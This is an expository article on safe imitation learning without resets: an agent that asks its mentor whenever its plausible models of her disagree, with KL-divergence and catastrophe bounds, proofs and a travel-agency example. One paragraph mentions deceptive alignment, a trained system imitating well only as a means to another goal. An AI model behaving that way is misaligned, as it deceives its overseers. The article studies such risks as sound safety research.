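# Bounding how far a learning agent can drift from a safe mentor it queries

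## The problem: learning from a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

Imitation learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying someone who already acts well. The program, or agent, receives observations, picks actions, and tries to pick them with the same probabilities as a trusted mentor would. Most of the theory lets the agent practise in episodes, with the world going back to its starting point after each one. A harder version of the problem drops the restarts. The agent gets one unbroken run and learns as it goes, and the mentor stands by to take over any single decision. How far can the agent's behaviour drift from the mentor's under those conditions, and how much likelier does a disaster become? Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give what they describe as the first formal results for an imitator in a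 world that never resets. (They call the mentor the "demonstrator".)

Their example of the difference is a driving agent, whose world restarts if it gets a new car after every crash but not if it has only one car. Accurate simulation would avoid the difficulty, since the agent could crash repeatedly in software, but many settings are too complex to simulate. A sales representative who deals with clients by email can't restart a relationship that has gone wrong, and no simulator could predict what all those clients will want.

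### Why trial and error is dangerous here

The standard way for a machine to learn to act is reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. To find those actions it has to explore, which means doing things whose consequences it does not yet know. Much of the theory assumes ergodicity, the property that some course of action leads from any state of the world to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that exploring an ergodic world carries no real danger, because the agent can recover from every mistake. They prove that without ergodicity, and given one assumption about the environment, an agent that explores thoroughly enough to guarantee eventual optimality ends up destroyed or incapacitated. One of the three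 recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not be sure and might be missing out on something enormous.

Regret, the usual measure of a learning algorithm's performance, hides the problem. It is the gap between what the agent earns and what a good reference policy would have earned, and a typical guarantee is that the average regret per step shrinks to zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that such a guarantee allows any number of mistakes, however severe, as long as the average falls. That may be fine for a program that recommends films, but it is a bad target for a surgical robot. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, similarly criticizes optimism, the common exploration rule of treating an untested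 option as good until evidence counts against it, because it relies on later gains making up for early losses.

An agent may not be able to learn safely through caution alone. Plaut's 2025 paper studies an agent with no mentor that can abstain from acting and collect a fixed safe reward. It finds that if every input lies far from anything the agent already knows, the agent has no safe way to discover when acting would be beneficial. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) instead adds a filter alongside the agent. A learned critic estimates the chance that the agent can still return to its starting conditions, and the agent's ordinary policy keeps control only while that estimate stays above a threshold. But the critic's training relies on an oracle that labels the states with no way out, and in an unfamiliar world nobody may know which states those are.

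### Asking instead of trying

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) state in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that an agent cannot guarantee safety by itself in fully general environments, so it needs some outside guidance. The proposal here is to leave all the exploring to the mentor. The agent acts when it is confident of what she would do, and otherwise asks her to act and learns by watching.

An agent that imitates a mentor only has to predict what that mentor, a person or a trusted program, would do. It doesn't have to find out which actions are dangerous or how the world works. Whenever it is unsure of a prediction, it asks the mentor for help.

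The mentor's job is also made easier because she doesn't have to inspect the agent's proposals and veto the bad ones. In the curiosity paper, Cohen and colleagues argue that in a complex environment, a mentor may never carry out some very dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger even if she saw it coming. She would then fail to veto the sequence, but an agent that only does what she would do would still avoid it.

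Each query takes up the mentor's time, and Plaut notes that a capable mentor can be costly, or impractical at scale. An agent that asked at every step would match the mentor perfectly but save her no time, so a useful guarantee has to hold as queries become rare. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm whose query rate falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would certainly have avoided one. To rule out this worst case, what the agent learns when it asks has to carry over to situations in which it doesn't. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's positive results assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, and that her policy comes from a class simple enough to learn. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda instead assume realizability, which means that the mentor's true policy is among the candidates with which the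 agent begins.

### The parts of the model

A toy example in the imitation paper helps make the definitions concrete. A travel agency has three fussy clients, and the mentor is the employee who looks after them. When a client wants a restaurant for the night, she tells a colleague, yes or no, whether it should have lots of vegetarian options, have a Michelin star, serve unfamiliar local specialities, and photograph well for Instagram. Clients like variety, so her answers vary from night to night. She chooses them by feel and couldn't write down the probabilities behind them. The agent is meant to free up some of her time. A client quits if she can tell that the recommendations no longer fit her taste.

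At each step the agent or the mentor takes an action (yes, yes, no, yes) and an observation follows (client 2 needs a restaurant tonight). The *history* contains each action so far, the observation that followed it, and whether the agent or the mentor chose the action. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to every action after every possible history; π(a | h) is the probability of action a after history h. The *environment* is the rule that gives the probability of each next observation, given the history and the latest action. Both rules may depend on the entire history, so a situation may never repeat. A *query* is a step at which the agent lets the mentor choose the action. Her action takes effect in the world, and the agent sees it.

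Since the agent does not know the mentor's policy, it starts with a set of models of her. In the agency, each client has four questions, and for each question the mentor's chance of answering yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Twelve questions with three possibilities each make 3¹² = 531,441 models. The *prior* gives each model a positive weight, and the weights sum to 1. The set can be infinite as long as it is countable. For example, it could contain all programs that compute a policy in linear time, with shorter programs getting more weight. The prior weight on the true model, w, will be important later.

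The *posterior* is what the weights become after evidence. For each model, multiply its prior weight by the probability it gave to every action the mentor chose, then rescale the results to sum to 1:

posterior weight of π ∝ prior weight of π × product, over queried steps, of π(the mentor's action | the history at that step)

The agent updates its weights only on steps where it queries the mentor, because its own choices are not evidence about her. Suppose it starts with weight 1/3 on each of the three possibilities for one client's Michelin question. It queries the mentor and she answers yes, so the weights move to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. At the next query she answers no. The model on which she always answers yes assigned that answer probability zero, so its weight falls to zero and stays there, and the other two models now have weight 1/2 each.

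### Measuring drift, and in which direction

The mentor's answers are random, so the agent can differ from her on a given night without being a bad imitator. What matters is how far apart the two probability distributions are. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

This is the average, over actions drawn from P, of the log of the ratio between an action's probability under P and its probability under Q. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when P and Q agree everywhere and positive otherwise.

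Suppose the mentor asks for a star with probability 2/3, and the agent does so with probability 1/2. The divergence from agent to mentor is ½ ln(½ ÷ ⅔) + ½ ln(½ ÷ ⅓) = ½(−0.288) + ½(0.405), or about 0.059 nats. The divergence from mentor to agent is about 0.057 nats, so the order hardly matters here. But if one distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that the other allows, the divergence can be infinite in one direction and finite in the other.

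| Agent (yes, no) | Mentor (yes, no) | Agent to mentor | Mentor to agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 1, 0 | infinite | 0.010 |
| 1, 0 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.405 | infinite |

The middle row describes a client who insists on a Michelin star. The mentor never answers no for her, and in the toy example a single no makes her quit. If the agent has even a 1% chance of answering no, the divergence from agent to mentor is infinite. The divergence from mentor to agent is only about 0.01 nats, even though that answer would lose the client.

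In the last row the agent always asks for a star, whereas the mentor would sometimes leave it out. The agent only does things she might do, but its repertoire is narrower. The agent-to-mentor divergence is ln 1.5, or 0.405. More generally, if the agent drops actions that the mentor takes with total probability p and keeps the rest in her proportions, the divergence is ln(1/(1 − p)). Dropping 1% of her behaviour gives a divergence of 0.01 nats, and dropping half gives 0.69.

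This asymmetry is useful for a safety argument because if the agent-to-mentor divergence is finite, the agent never does what the mentor would never do. In the imitation paper, Cohen and colleagues describe this in terms of events, where the mentor may bring about some that the agent never would, but not the other way round. Language-model developers commonly apply the same idea when they use a KL penalty to keep a model near a trusted policy while it trains for reward. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) summarize this practice in the second half of their title, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

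### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The *one-step divergence* compares the agent with the mentor at a single step, given a particular history. It accounts for queries, since an agent that queries with probability θ takes its action from the mentor's own distribution with that probability. In the last row of the table, where the agent never queries, the divergence is 0.405 nats each time that client wants a restaurant.

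The *whole-history divergence* compares two distributions over complete records of actions and observations up to some time t, one when the agent runs and one when the mentor makes every choice. The records leave out who made each choice, since including it would make the two distributions trivially easy to tell apart. One-step divergences accumulate, so twelve of those recommendations add up to about 4.9 nats, which is no longer a mild divergence. The toy clients keep a similar tally. Each quits once some other set of probabilities explains her recommendations more than 100 times better than her real preferences do. If the other three answers are as they should be, an unbroken run of yeses on the Michelin question exceeds that threshold at the twelfth recommendation, because 1.5¹² is about 130. So omissions can also do harm, though it takes time.

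The probability of a particular bad event, such as client 2 quitting within a year, can change quite differently from the divergence. Suppose the mentor takes some ruinous action with probability 0.0001 and the agent takes it with probability 0.01. The agent is a hundred times more likely to take the action, yet the one-step divergence is only 0.036 nats, less than in the first row of the table. Conversely, if the mentor takes each of two equally good roads half the time and the agent always takes the same one, the divergence is 0.69 nats per trip, but the agent's choice puts nobody in danger. A bound on divergence does limit the probability of disaster, but deriving that limit requires a separate argument, and the limit is looser than one might hope.

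### What "safe" means, and what it leaves out

The aim is for the agent to be about as safe as the mentor. The claim is that if an event would have been very unlikely had the mentor acted the whole time, it stays unlikely when the agent acts instead, and one can calculate how unlikely. Nobody has to list the possible disasters in advance or explain what makes them bad, because the claim covers any disaster the mentor reliably avoids.

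For the same reason, the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that their bounds become trivial if the mentor is certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. They think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. Whether a mentor is safe also depends on the task, so an agent learning to fly needs a pilot and one learning to operate needs a surgeon.

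A mentor who is safe when she acts from the start might be unsafe when she takes over partway through. Ebtekar and Cohen raise this concern about their own agent, whose mentors must continue from whatever situation other policies have left. A careful driver who has never skidded may not know how to handle a car that is already skidding. The concern seems smaller for a pure imitator, because the bounds compare whole histories, including the events that lead to the skid. If the mentor would rarely have got into a skid, the bounds limit how often the agent does. An agent with its own goals has more ways to reach situations unfamiliar to the mentor.

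Staying close to a safe mentor also doesn't guarantee good performance. An agent that faithfully copies a mediocre mentor will be mediocre, and one that avoids everything unprecedented gives up good actions the mentor never thought of.

Researchers also disagree about whether very capable imitators of humans would be safe at all. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) respond to six arguments that a sufficiently advanced learner trained to imitate people would pose an extinction risk, and conclude that all six are wrong. One is the deceptive alignment argument, which says that training could produce a system that imitates well only as a means to some other end. The KL bounds do not address this argument, because they assume an agent that applies Bayes' rule exactly to its models of the mentor and do not show that a real training process would produce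 anything like it.

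## Building an imitator that asks when its models of the mentor disagree

Cohen and colleagues' agent has no separate training phase. From its first step, it acts alone to the extent that its plausible models of the mentor agree about what she would do, and otherwise asks her. At the start the models disagree about almost everything, so the mentor chooses most of the actions. The agent gradually takes over as her answers make the wrong models less plausible. Apart from the models and their prior weights, the designer sets only the caution parameter α, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how implausible a model must be before the agent ignores it.

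### The procedure

At each step the agent does four things:

1. If the mentor chose the previous action, update the posterior weights by the rule in the previous section. If the agent chose it, leave them alone.
2. Rank the models from heaviest to lightest. Keep the model in nth place if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of the first n models, itself included. The models that pass form the *top set*.
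3. Give each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
4. Take each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, θ, ask the mentor to act.

In symbols, after a history h,

agent's own probability of a = min π(a | h), over the models π in the top set

θ = 1 − Σₐ min π(a | h)

The history that the models use to make predictions includes the agent's own actions, but counting those actions as evidence about the mentor would mislead the agent. Suppose only two models of the Michelin question remain, with equal weight. In one, the mentor answers yes with probability 2/3, and in the other she always answers yes. The lowest probability of "no" is zero, so every answer the agent gives by itself is a yes. If it counted those answers as evidence, each would multiply the odds in favour of "always yes"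 by 1.5. After ten of them the odds would be about 58 to 1, even though none of the answers came from the mentor.

The agent needs a cut-off like α because the mentor's choices are random. If they were deterministic, the agent could discard a model at its first wrong prediction. Instead, a surprising answer only lowers a model's weight, unless the model gave that answer zero probability. The agent therefore has to decide when a model is too unlikely to consider.

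A flat cut-off on the weights would be simpler than the rule in step 2, but it can leave the agent with no models. With 531,441 equally likely models, each has a weight of about 0.000002, so a cut-off of 0.00001 would exclude them all. The ranked rule always keeps at least the heaviest model. It also keeps at most 1/α models, because the nth model is no heavier than the average of the first n and so holds at most 1/n of their combined weight. In this example it would keep 100,000 models, using an arbitrary rule to break ties.

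The query probability θ measures disagreement within the top set. When the set holds just two models, θ is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. It is 0 if they agree exactly and 1 if they have no action in common. Adding a model to the set can only lower the minimum probability assigned to each action, so it can only raise θ. A smaller α lets more models into the set, which makes the agent ask more.

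θ doesn't measure whether the models are right. If every model in the top set makes the same wrong prediction, the agent acts on it without asking.

### One decision by hand

Take the client from the previous section at the point where the mentor has answered yes once to the Michelin question, which leaves the three models with these weights:

| Model's chance of yes | Weight | Combined weight down to this row | Weight ÷ combined weight |
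|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 0.40 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 1 | 0.17 |

A model is in the top set if the number in the last column is at least α. With α = 0.1, all three qualify. The lowest probability of yes is 1/3 (bottom row), and the lowest probability of no is 0 (top row). So the agent answers yes by itself with probability 1/3, never answers no by itself, and asks the mentor with probability 2/3.

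Suppose it asks and she answers no, which leaves only the lower two models, with weight 1/2 each. The lowest probability either model gives is 1/3 for yes and 1/3 for no, so θ falls to 1/3. From now on the agent sometimes answers no without asking, because both remaining models give that answer a positive probability.

If she answers yes instead, the weights become 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14. The last is about 0.07, which is below α, so the bottom model leaves the top set. The lowest probability of yes rises to 2/3 and θ is again 1/3.

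In the table's example, a larger α makes the agent ask less often. Setting α to 0.2 excludes the bottom model, and the agent asks with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. Setting it to 0.5 leaves only "always yes", so the agent answers yes every time and never asks, which means its weights never change. If the mentor's true probability of yes is 2/3, the agent never corrects its mistake, and this client quits at the twelfth straight yes.

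An ordinary Bayesian imitator would take the weighted average of the models' probabilities instead of the minimum. With the weights in the table, it would answer no with probability 2/9. That is a sensible forecast, but a bad way to act when the client may be one who leaves at the first no. In their later paper on reinforcement learning, Cohen and colleagues make the general point that in a new situation, a Bayesian imitator has to give meaningful probability to actions the mentor would never take, because it has too little information to rule them out. Taking the minimum rules out any action to which even one model in the top set assigns zero probability.

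One far-fetched model with just enough weight to enter the top set can stop the agent from taking an ordinary action on its own. If every action has zero probability under some model in the top set, the agent can only ask. Asking is safe as long as the mentor is, so this is an inconvenience that takes up her time.

### Why the true policy stays in the top set

The minimum protects the client only while the mentor's true policy is in the top set, because the lowest probability that the set's models give an action then can't exceed the true one. The agent is therefore no more likely to take an action by itself than the mentor would be, and it never does by itself what she would never do. If the true policy drops out, this protection lapses. It may not come back, because if the remaining models are wrong but agree, the agent doesn't query the mentor and so gets no new evidence.

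Cohen and colleagues prove that this is unlikely. With probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the prior weight on the true policy, the true policy is in the top set at every step, forever. In the worked example w is 1/3, so α = 0.1 gives a 70% guarantee and α = 0.5 gives none.

The proof uses a quantity z, which is 1 divided by the current posterior weight of the true policy. It starts at 1/w. A large z means that the agent has nearly ruled out the true policy, so the proof aims to show that this rarely happens.

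The tool is the *supermartingale*, a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given everything so far, is never more than the present value. If the two are always equal, the sequence is also a *martingale*. A gambler's money is a supermartingale if every bet is fair or unfavourable.

If the sequence can't go below zero, then by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. Suppose a gambler starts with £1, can't go into debt, and stops on reaching £100. Her expected final sum can't exceed £1, so her chance of reaching £100 is at most 1/100. A higher chance would by itself add more than £1 to the expectation. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain the same argument with a share price. If holding the share never makes money on average, its price can't be too likely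 to grow by a large factor.

It remains to show that z is a supermartingale. When the agent acts by itself, the weights don't change and neither does z. When it queries, the mentor picks action a with her true probability d(a). Let m(a) be the average probability of a across all the models, weighted by their current posterior weights. By Bayes' rule, the true policy's weight is multiplied by d(a)/m(a), so z is multiplied by m(a)/d(a). The expected new value of z is therefore

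Σₐ d(a) × z × m(a)/d(a) = z × Σₐ m(a) ≤ z

where the sums run over the actions she might take. The d(a) terms cancel, and the m(a) terms sum to at most 1 because m is a probability distribution.

We can check this with the numbers in the table. Suppose the true model gives "yes" a probability of 2/3. Its weight is 1/3, so z = 3. The weighted average probability is 7/9 for "yes" and 2/9 for "no". If she answers yes, the true model's weight falls to 2/7 and z rises to 3.5. If she answers no, the weight rises to 1/2 and z falls to 2. The expected value of z is 2/3 × 3.5 + 1/3 × 2 = 3, the same as its starting value. If the true model is "always yes", z starts at 2 and is certain to fall to about 1.56, because the average gave some probability to "no", which never happens.

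Ville's inequality now finishes the proof. For the true policy's weight to fall to α, z has to rise from 1/w to 1/α, which is a factor of w/α. The chance that this ever happens is at most α/w. As long as it doesn't happen, the weight stays above α. The combined weight in step 2 can never exceed 1, so a model with weight above α always passes the test. (The reverse isn't true, and a model with less weight than α may pass as well, so the guarantee errs on the safe side.)

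The bound covers all steps at once, so it avoids adding up a small risk for each step, a sum that would eventually exceed any limit over an unlimited run. It also doesn't require the agent to work out which model is true. If two models make identical predictions for a thousand years and differ only afterwards, their relative weights don't change during that time, and the agent continues to consider both.

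The calculation doesn't involve the environment, which may present situations in any order, even one chosen to mislead the agent. It requires only that the mentor draws her answer from her true policy whenever the agent asks. The agent decides whether to ask by a random draw that doesn't depend on what the mentor is about to answer, so the answers it sees are not a biased sample. This stage also doesn't require fairness, the assumption that nobody reacts to who chose an action.

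Bengio and colleagues prove the same result for models of the world in general and note that the underlying limit on how far the truth's weight can fall is tight. We therefore shouldn't expect a cleverer proof to remove the α/w.

The same argument is used in statistics. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) applies Ville's inequality to experiments that compare two versions of something, to limit the chance of wrongly concluding that they perform alike. That guarantee is an average over the differences the prior allows, so the error rate can be higher for a particular small difference. The imitation guarantee holds for the agent's specific mentor, but this requires dividing by w, which makes the bound looser.

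### How small to make α

To keep the chance of losing the true policy below δ, the designer needs to set α below δ × w. If w is one in a million and δ is one in a thousand, α has to be below one in a billion. The advice in the imitation paper is to set α a few orders of magnitude below w.

But nobody knows w. Cohen and colleagues observe that the designer would have to know the mentor's policy to know its weight, and would then have no need to learn the policy. They say they can offer no general guidance on estimating w, because it depends entirely on the prior.

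If the designer guesses too low, the agent only asks more than it needs to. But if the guess is a thousand times too high, a planned risk of one in a thousand becomes no guarantee, and the agent shows no sign of the problem.

With very broad priors, w and α become extremely small. A common choice in theory gives weight 2⁻ᴸ to a program L bits long. Even a policy that fits into 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary text, has a w of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be smaller still. The toy example avoids this because its designers gave the agent a short list of possibilities.

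A smaller α admits more models, and a model that would have dropped out after a few unlucky predictions now takes many to drop out and can keep prompting the agent to ask until it does. A later section derives a general bound on lifetime querying that grows with the cube of 1/α, so making α ten times smaller makes the bound a thousand times larger. That is a worst case, and the travel agency example needs far fewer queries.

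Some experimental evidence on the effect of α comes from a different kind of system, in which Bengio and colleagues use the top set to screen the actions of an agent that has no mentor. The agent plays a slot machine with ten arms whose average payouts depend on ten hidden bits, and the machine explodes if a payout exceeds a limit. The screen blocks an arm if the risk of an explosion is above a threshold under any theory in the top set.

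Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 plays each, the screen rejected little when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was near 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. An imitator with a tiny α has a mentor to ask for help, whereas this agent can only stop.

Bengio and colleagues also checked how loose the guarantee is by measuring how often the most pessimistic theory in the top set gave a risk at least as high as the true one. With 1,024 equally likely settings of the hidden bits, the guarantee gives no useful bound for any α above about 0.001, but at larger values the actual frequency was well above the guaranteed minimum. A larger α than the theory recommends may still be unsafe. For arms with a true 50% risk of explosion, a large α usually led to an underestimate, and the high average came from the less dangerous arms.

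The designer can make α less demanding by raising w before the agent starts acting. The mentor chooses every action for the first N steps, and the designer treats the posterior at that point as the new prior. The same proof then holds with the truth's new weight in place of w.

How much this helps depends on how the models differ. If half the weight is on models that confidently predict one action and half on models that confidently predict another, the mentor's choice roughly doubles the weight on the truth. About nineteen such doublings would raise that weight from 1/531,441 to nearly 1. Cohen and colleagues also describe an unfavourable case, in which many models each match the truth except at one step, which is different for each model. Each query then eliminates only one model, and the weight on the truth barely increases. They present this as an informal argument and don't claim that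 pre-training removes the problem in general.

Pre-training also teaches the agent only about situations that come up during it. Suppose that in the travel agency only client 1 needed restaurants during the initial period. The agent might then know that client's tastes almost perfectly, but 3⁸ = 6,561 possibilities would remain for the other two clients, so the true model's weight could be no better than about 1/6,561. The designer can't read the new weight off the posterior, since nobody knows which model is true. A posterior concentrated on a few models does make the weight easier to guess.

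### The travel agency in numbers

The travel agency's agent has 17 possible actions. Sixteen are the combinations of four yes-or-no answers, and the other is to do nothing when no client needs a restaurant. With its 531,441 models and α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the agent runs for 32,768 steps. Clients need restaurants at random, and on about five steps in eight none of them do. Every model predicts "do nothing" on those steps, so the agent has no reason to ask the mentor.

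Across 20 runs with different random seeds, no client ever quit, and the agent made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, querying on about 1.5% of all steps. It is fairer to count only the roughly 12,300 steps per run on which a client appeared, since nobody needed anything on the others. The agent asked on about 4% of the steps with a client and handled the rest alone.

The posterior weights printed in the paper are consistent with a uniform prior, which would make w equal to 1/531,441, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. Then α/w would be about 5.3 × 10⁻⁹, so the chance that the true policy ever leaves the top set would be at most about 1 in 190 million.

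Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), the preprint of the same paper, gives a snapshot of one run at step 1,000. For client 2, the mentor answers yes to the four questions with probabilities 2/3, 1, 1/3 and 1, so this client always gets a photogenic restaurant with a Michelin star. The weights show that the agent has asked about client 2 exactly 44 times by then. It now considers the strongest rival model for this client, which has the vegetarian question wrong, about 262,000 times less likely than the true one.

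With α at 10⁻¹⁴, that rival is still in the top set, along with several much less likely models. The mentor takes the action "no, yes, no, yes" with probability 2/9, while the models in the top set give it probabilities from 1/9 to 4/9. So the agent takes it by itself with probability 1/9, half as often as she would.

Doing the same sum for every action gives a total of 10/27, so the agent still asks about client 2 with probability 17/27, or 63%. With this α, the agent is cautious enough to ask that often even though it is almost certain of the right answer.

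Client 3 comes up less often in that run, so after 18 queries the agent still gives 20% weight to the wrong probability on the vegetarian question. The agent is more likely to ask about clients it knows less about. A fixed training period would have to last until the rarest client had appeared often enough for the agent to learn about them.

Rough arithmetic explains the total number of queries. If the mentor answers yes to a question with probability 2/3 and a rival model predicts 1/3, each yes doubles the odds in favour of the truth and each no halves them, for a net gain of about one doubling every three queries. The rival leaves the top set when the odds reach about 10¹⁴ to 1, which takes 46.5 doublings, or around 140 queries. On a question she always answers yes to, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 each time, so about 80 queries are enough. The agent keeps asking about a client until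 the slowest of the four questions is settled, and what it learns about one client does not carry over to the others. Three clients at somewhat more than 140 queries each gives a total close to the 487 that Cohen and colleagues report.

In this example, extra safety requires few extra queries, because the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/α, far more slowly than the cube of 1/α. Making α ten times smaller adds 3.3 doublings, or about ten queries per client and thirty in all. Raising α to 10⁻⁸ would cut the number of queries by a little over 40%, but α/w would rise a millionfold, from about 5 in a billion to about 5 in a thousand.

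Twenty runs without a loss are weak evidence of safety, since an agent that lost a client in one run out of twenty would still have a streak like this about 36% of the time. The theorem gives stronger assurance, but it assumes realizability, which the example satisfies by construction. The example is also easy for the agent because the unknowns are twelve separate numbers, each query about a client gives evidence on four of them, and a poor recommendation doesn't affect who needs a restaurant next. A learner whose models differ only subtly, or whose mistakes lead it into unfamiliar situations, would probably need to ask much more.

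## Bounding the divergence at a single step by the query probability

Before anyone acts, the agent can calculate the query probability θ from its own models, but not how far its behaviour diverges from the mentor's, because that depends on her true policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that the divergence at a single step is at most θ as long as the true policy is in the top set. In that case, an agent that asks with probability 0.01 is within 0.01 nats of the mentor at that step.

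### The derivation

For a fixed history, let d(a) be the probability that the mentor would take action a, and let i(a) be the probability that the agent takes a without asking, which is the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to a.

1. While the true policy is in the top set, i(a) ≤ d(a), as the previous section explained.
2. Action a can also come about through a query. The agent asks with probability θ, and the mentor then picks a with probability d(a). The total probability of a is therefore p(a) = i(a) + θd(a).
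3. Since i(a) is at most d(a), it follows that p(a) ≤ (1 + θ)d(a).
4. The divergence is the average of ln(p(a)/d(a)), weighted by p(a). By line 3, each of these logarithms is at most ln(1 + θ), so their average is too.

In symbols,

KL(p ‖ d) = Σₐ p(a) ln( p(a) / d(a) ) ≤ ln(1 + θ) ≤ θ

This is Lemma 12 in the imitation paper. The last inequality is a standard fact about logarithms and loosens the bound only slightly when θ is small. For example, when θ = 0.01, ln(1 + θ) is 0.00995. Actions with d(a) = 0 drop out of the sum, since the agent never takes them either.

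The lemma follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any environment and any number of actions. It doesn't require fairness, which matters only for comparing whole histories.

Line 3 is stronger than the divergence bound that follows from it. Since θ is at most 1, the agent is never more than twice as likely as the mentor to take any given action at a given step. In the earlier example, the mentor takes a ruinous action with probability 0.0001 and the agent takes it with probability 0.01, yet the divergence is only 0.036 nats. A divergence bound of 0.036 would allow this, but line 3 with θ = 0.036 limits the agent's probability to 0.0001036. The divergence is still useful because it is easy to add up over many steps.

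### What the agent does without help

The total p(a) includes the actions that the mentor chose, so it can make an agent that has learned nothing look like a perfect imitator. To see what the agent has learned, compare i(a) with d(a) directly. No gap d(a) − i(a) is negative, so the gaps sum to

Σₐ ( d(a) − i(a) ) = 1 − (1 − θ) = θ

Cohen and colleagues state this as "at most θ", but it equals θ whenever the mentor's probabilities sum to 1. In that case, an agent that queries the mentor 20% of the time leaves exactly 20% of the mentor's behaviour to her.

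This also limits how much of the mentor's behavior the agent can leave out. The gap d(a) − i(a) is at most θ for any action a, so an agent that never takes a common mentor action by itself must query often, and the mentor will often take that action when queried. Substituting this bound into line 2 gives p(a) ≥ d(a)². For example, if the mentor takes an action half the time, that action occurs at least a quarter of the time when the agent runs.

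The summed gap can't replace line 3 in the proof. *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) notes that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by this kind of measure while the KL divergence between them is arbitrarily large. In the earlier example of a client who insists on a Michelin star, a 1% chance of a no makes the divergence infinite, although the summed gap is only 0.02. A finite bound needs a limit on the ratio of the probabilities, which line 3 provides.

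### Two agents that ask equally often

The bound depends only on θ, but the divergence also depends on how the models disagree. Here are two agents facing a yes-or-no question, both with θ = 0.2. Each pair of numbers gives the probabilities of yes and no.

| | Rivals on both sides | Rival on one side |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor, d | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Other models in the top set | (0.6, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2) | (1, 0) |
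| Agent without asking, i | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.8, 0 |
| Agent in total, p | 0.74, 0.26 | 0.96, 0.04 |
| Ratio p/d | 1.06, 0.87 | 1.2, 0.2 |
| Divergence | 0.004 | 0.111 |
| Bound, ln 1.2 | 0.182 | 0.182 |

The bound is about 47 times too large for the first agent, and less than twice too large for the second.

The proof uses 1 + θ as the ratio for every action. The actual ratio is i(a)/d(a) + θ, which reaches 1 + θ only if no model in the top set gives the action less than its true probability. When one rival model underestimates yes and another underestimates no, i(a) is below the true probability for both answers, and the agent's choices stay roughly in the mentor's proportions. If i(a) were exactly proportional to the mentor's probabilities, the divergence would be zero for any θ.

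When the rival always says yes, the agent never says no by itself, so every no comes from a query. Yes reaches the maximum ratio of 1.2, and since the agent says yes 96% of the time, the average logarithm is close to its maximum. The 4% of cases in which the agent ends up with a no lower the average, because their logarithm is negative.

The travel agency is closer to the first column. At step 1,000 of the run described earlier, the agent was still asking about client 2 with probability 17/27, which gives a bound of 0.49 nats. The actual divergence, calculated over all four actions the mentor might take for this client, is about 0.01 nats. The most likely of these actions has probability 0.44 under the mentor and 0.39 under the agent.

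### How large the divergence can get

An agent that always asks has θ = 1 and takes every action from the mentor's own distribution. Its divergence is zero, but the formula gives a bound of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The proof sets i(a) = d(a) for every action, which is impossible when θ = 1 because each i(a) is then zero. The same problem is milder when θ is between 0 and 1, because if every action had the ratio 1 + θ, the agent's probabilities would sum to more than 1.

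A result of Binette (2018), in *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities*, removes this slack. He finds the largest possible KL divergence between two distributions when the ratio of their probabilities has to stay between two given limits. For our agent, the limits are θ and 1 + θ, since i(a)/d(a) lies between 0 and 1. Putting them into his formula gives

largest divergence = (1 − θ²) ln(1 + θ) + θ² ln θ

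| θ | Largest divergence | ln(1 + θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.00995 |
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.182 |
| 0.4 | 0.136 | 0.336 |
| 0.8 | 0.069 | 0.588 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 |

Binette's argument uses convexity. The divergence is the average of r ln r over the mentor's actions, where r is the ratio p(a)/d(a). The average of r is always 1. Because r ln r curves upwards, its average is largest when r takes only its two extreme values. That happens when the mentor takes some group of actions with total probability θ, a rival model gives those actions zero probability, and no model underestimates the probability of any other action. The one-sided agent in the earlier table fits this description, so 0.111 is the largest divergence possible when θ = 0.2.

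The worst-case divergence is largest near θ = 0.4, at about 0.14 nats. While the true policy is in the top set, no single step can add more than that, however much the models disagree. Another of Binette's inequalities implies that, for any set of actions, the agent's chance of taking one of them differs from the mentor's by at most θ(1 − θ), which is never more than 25 percentage points.

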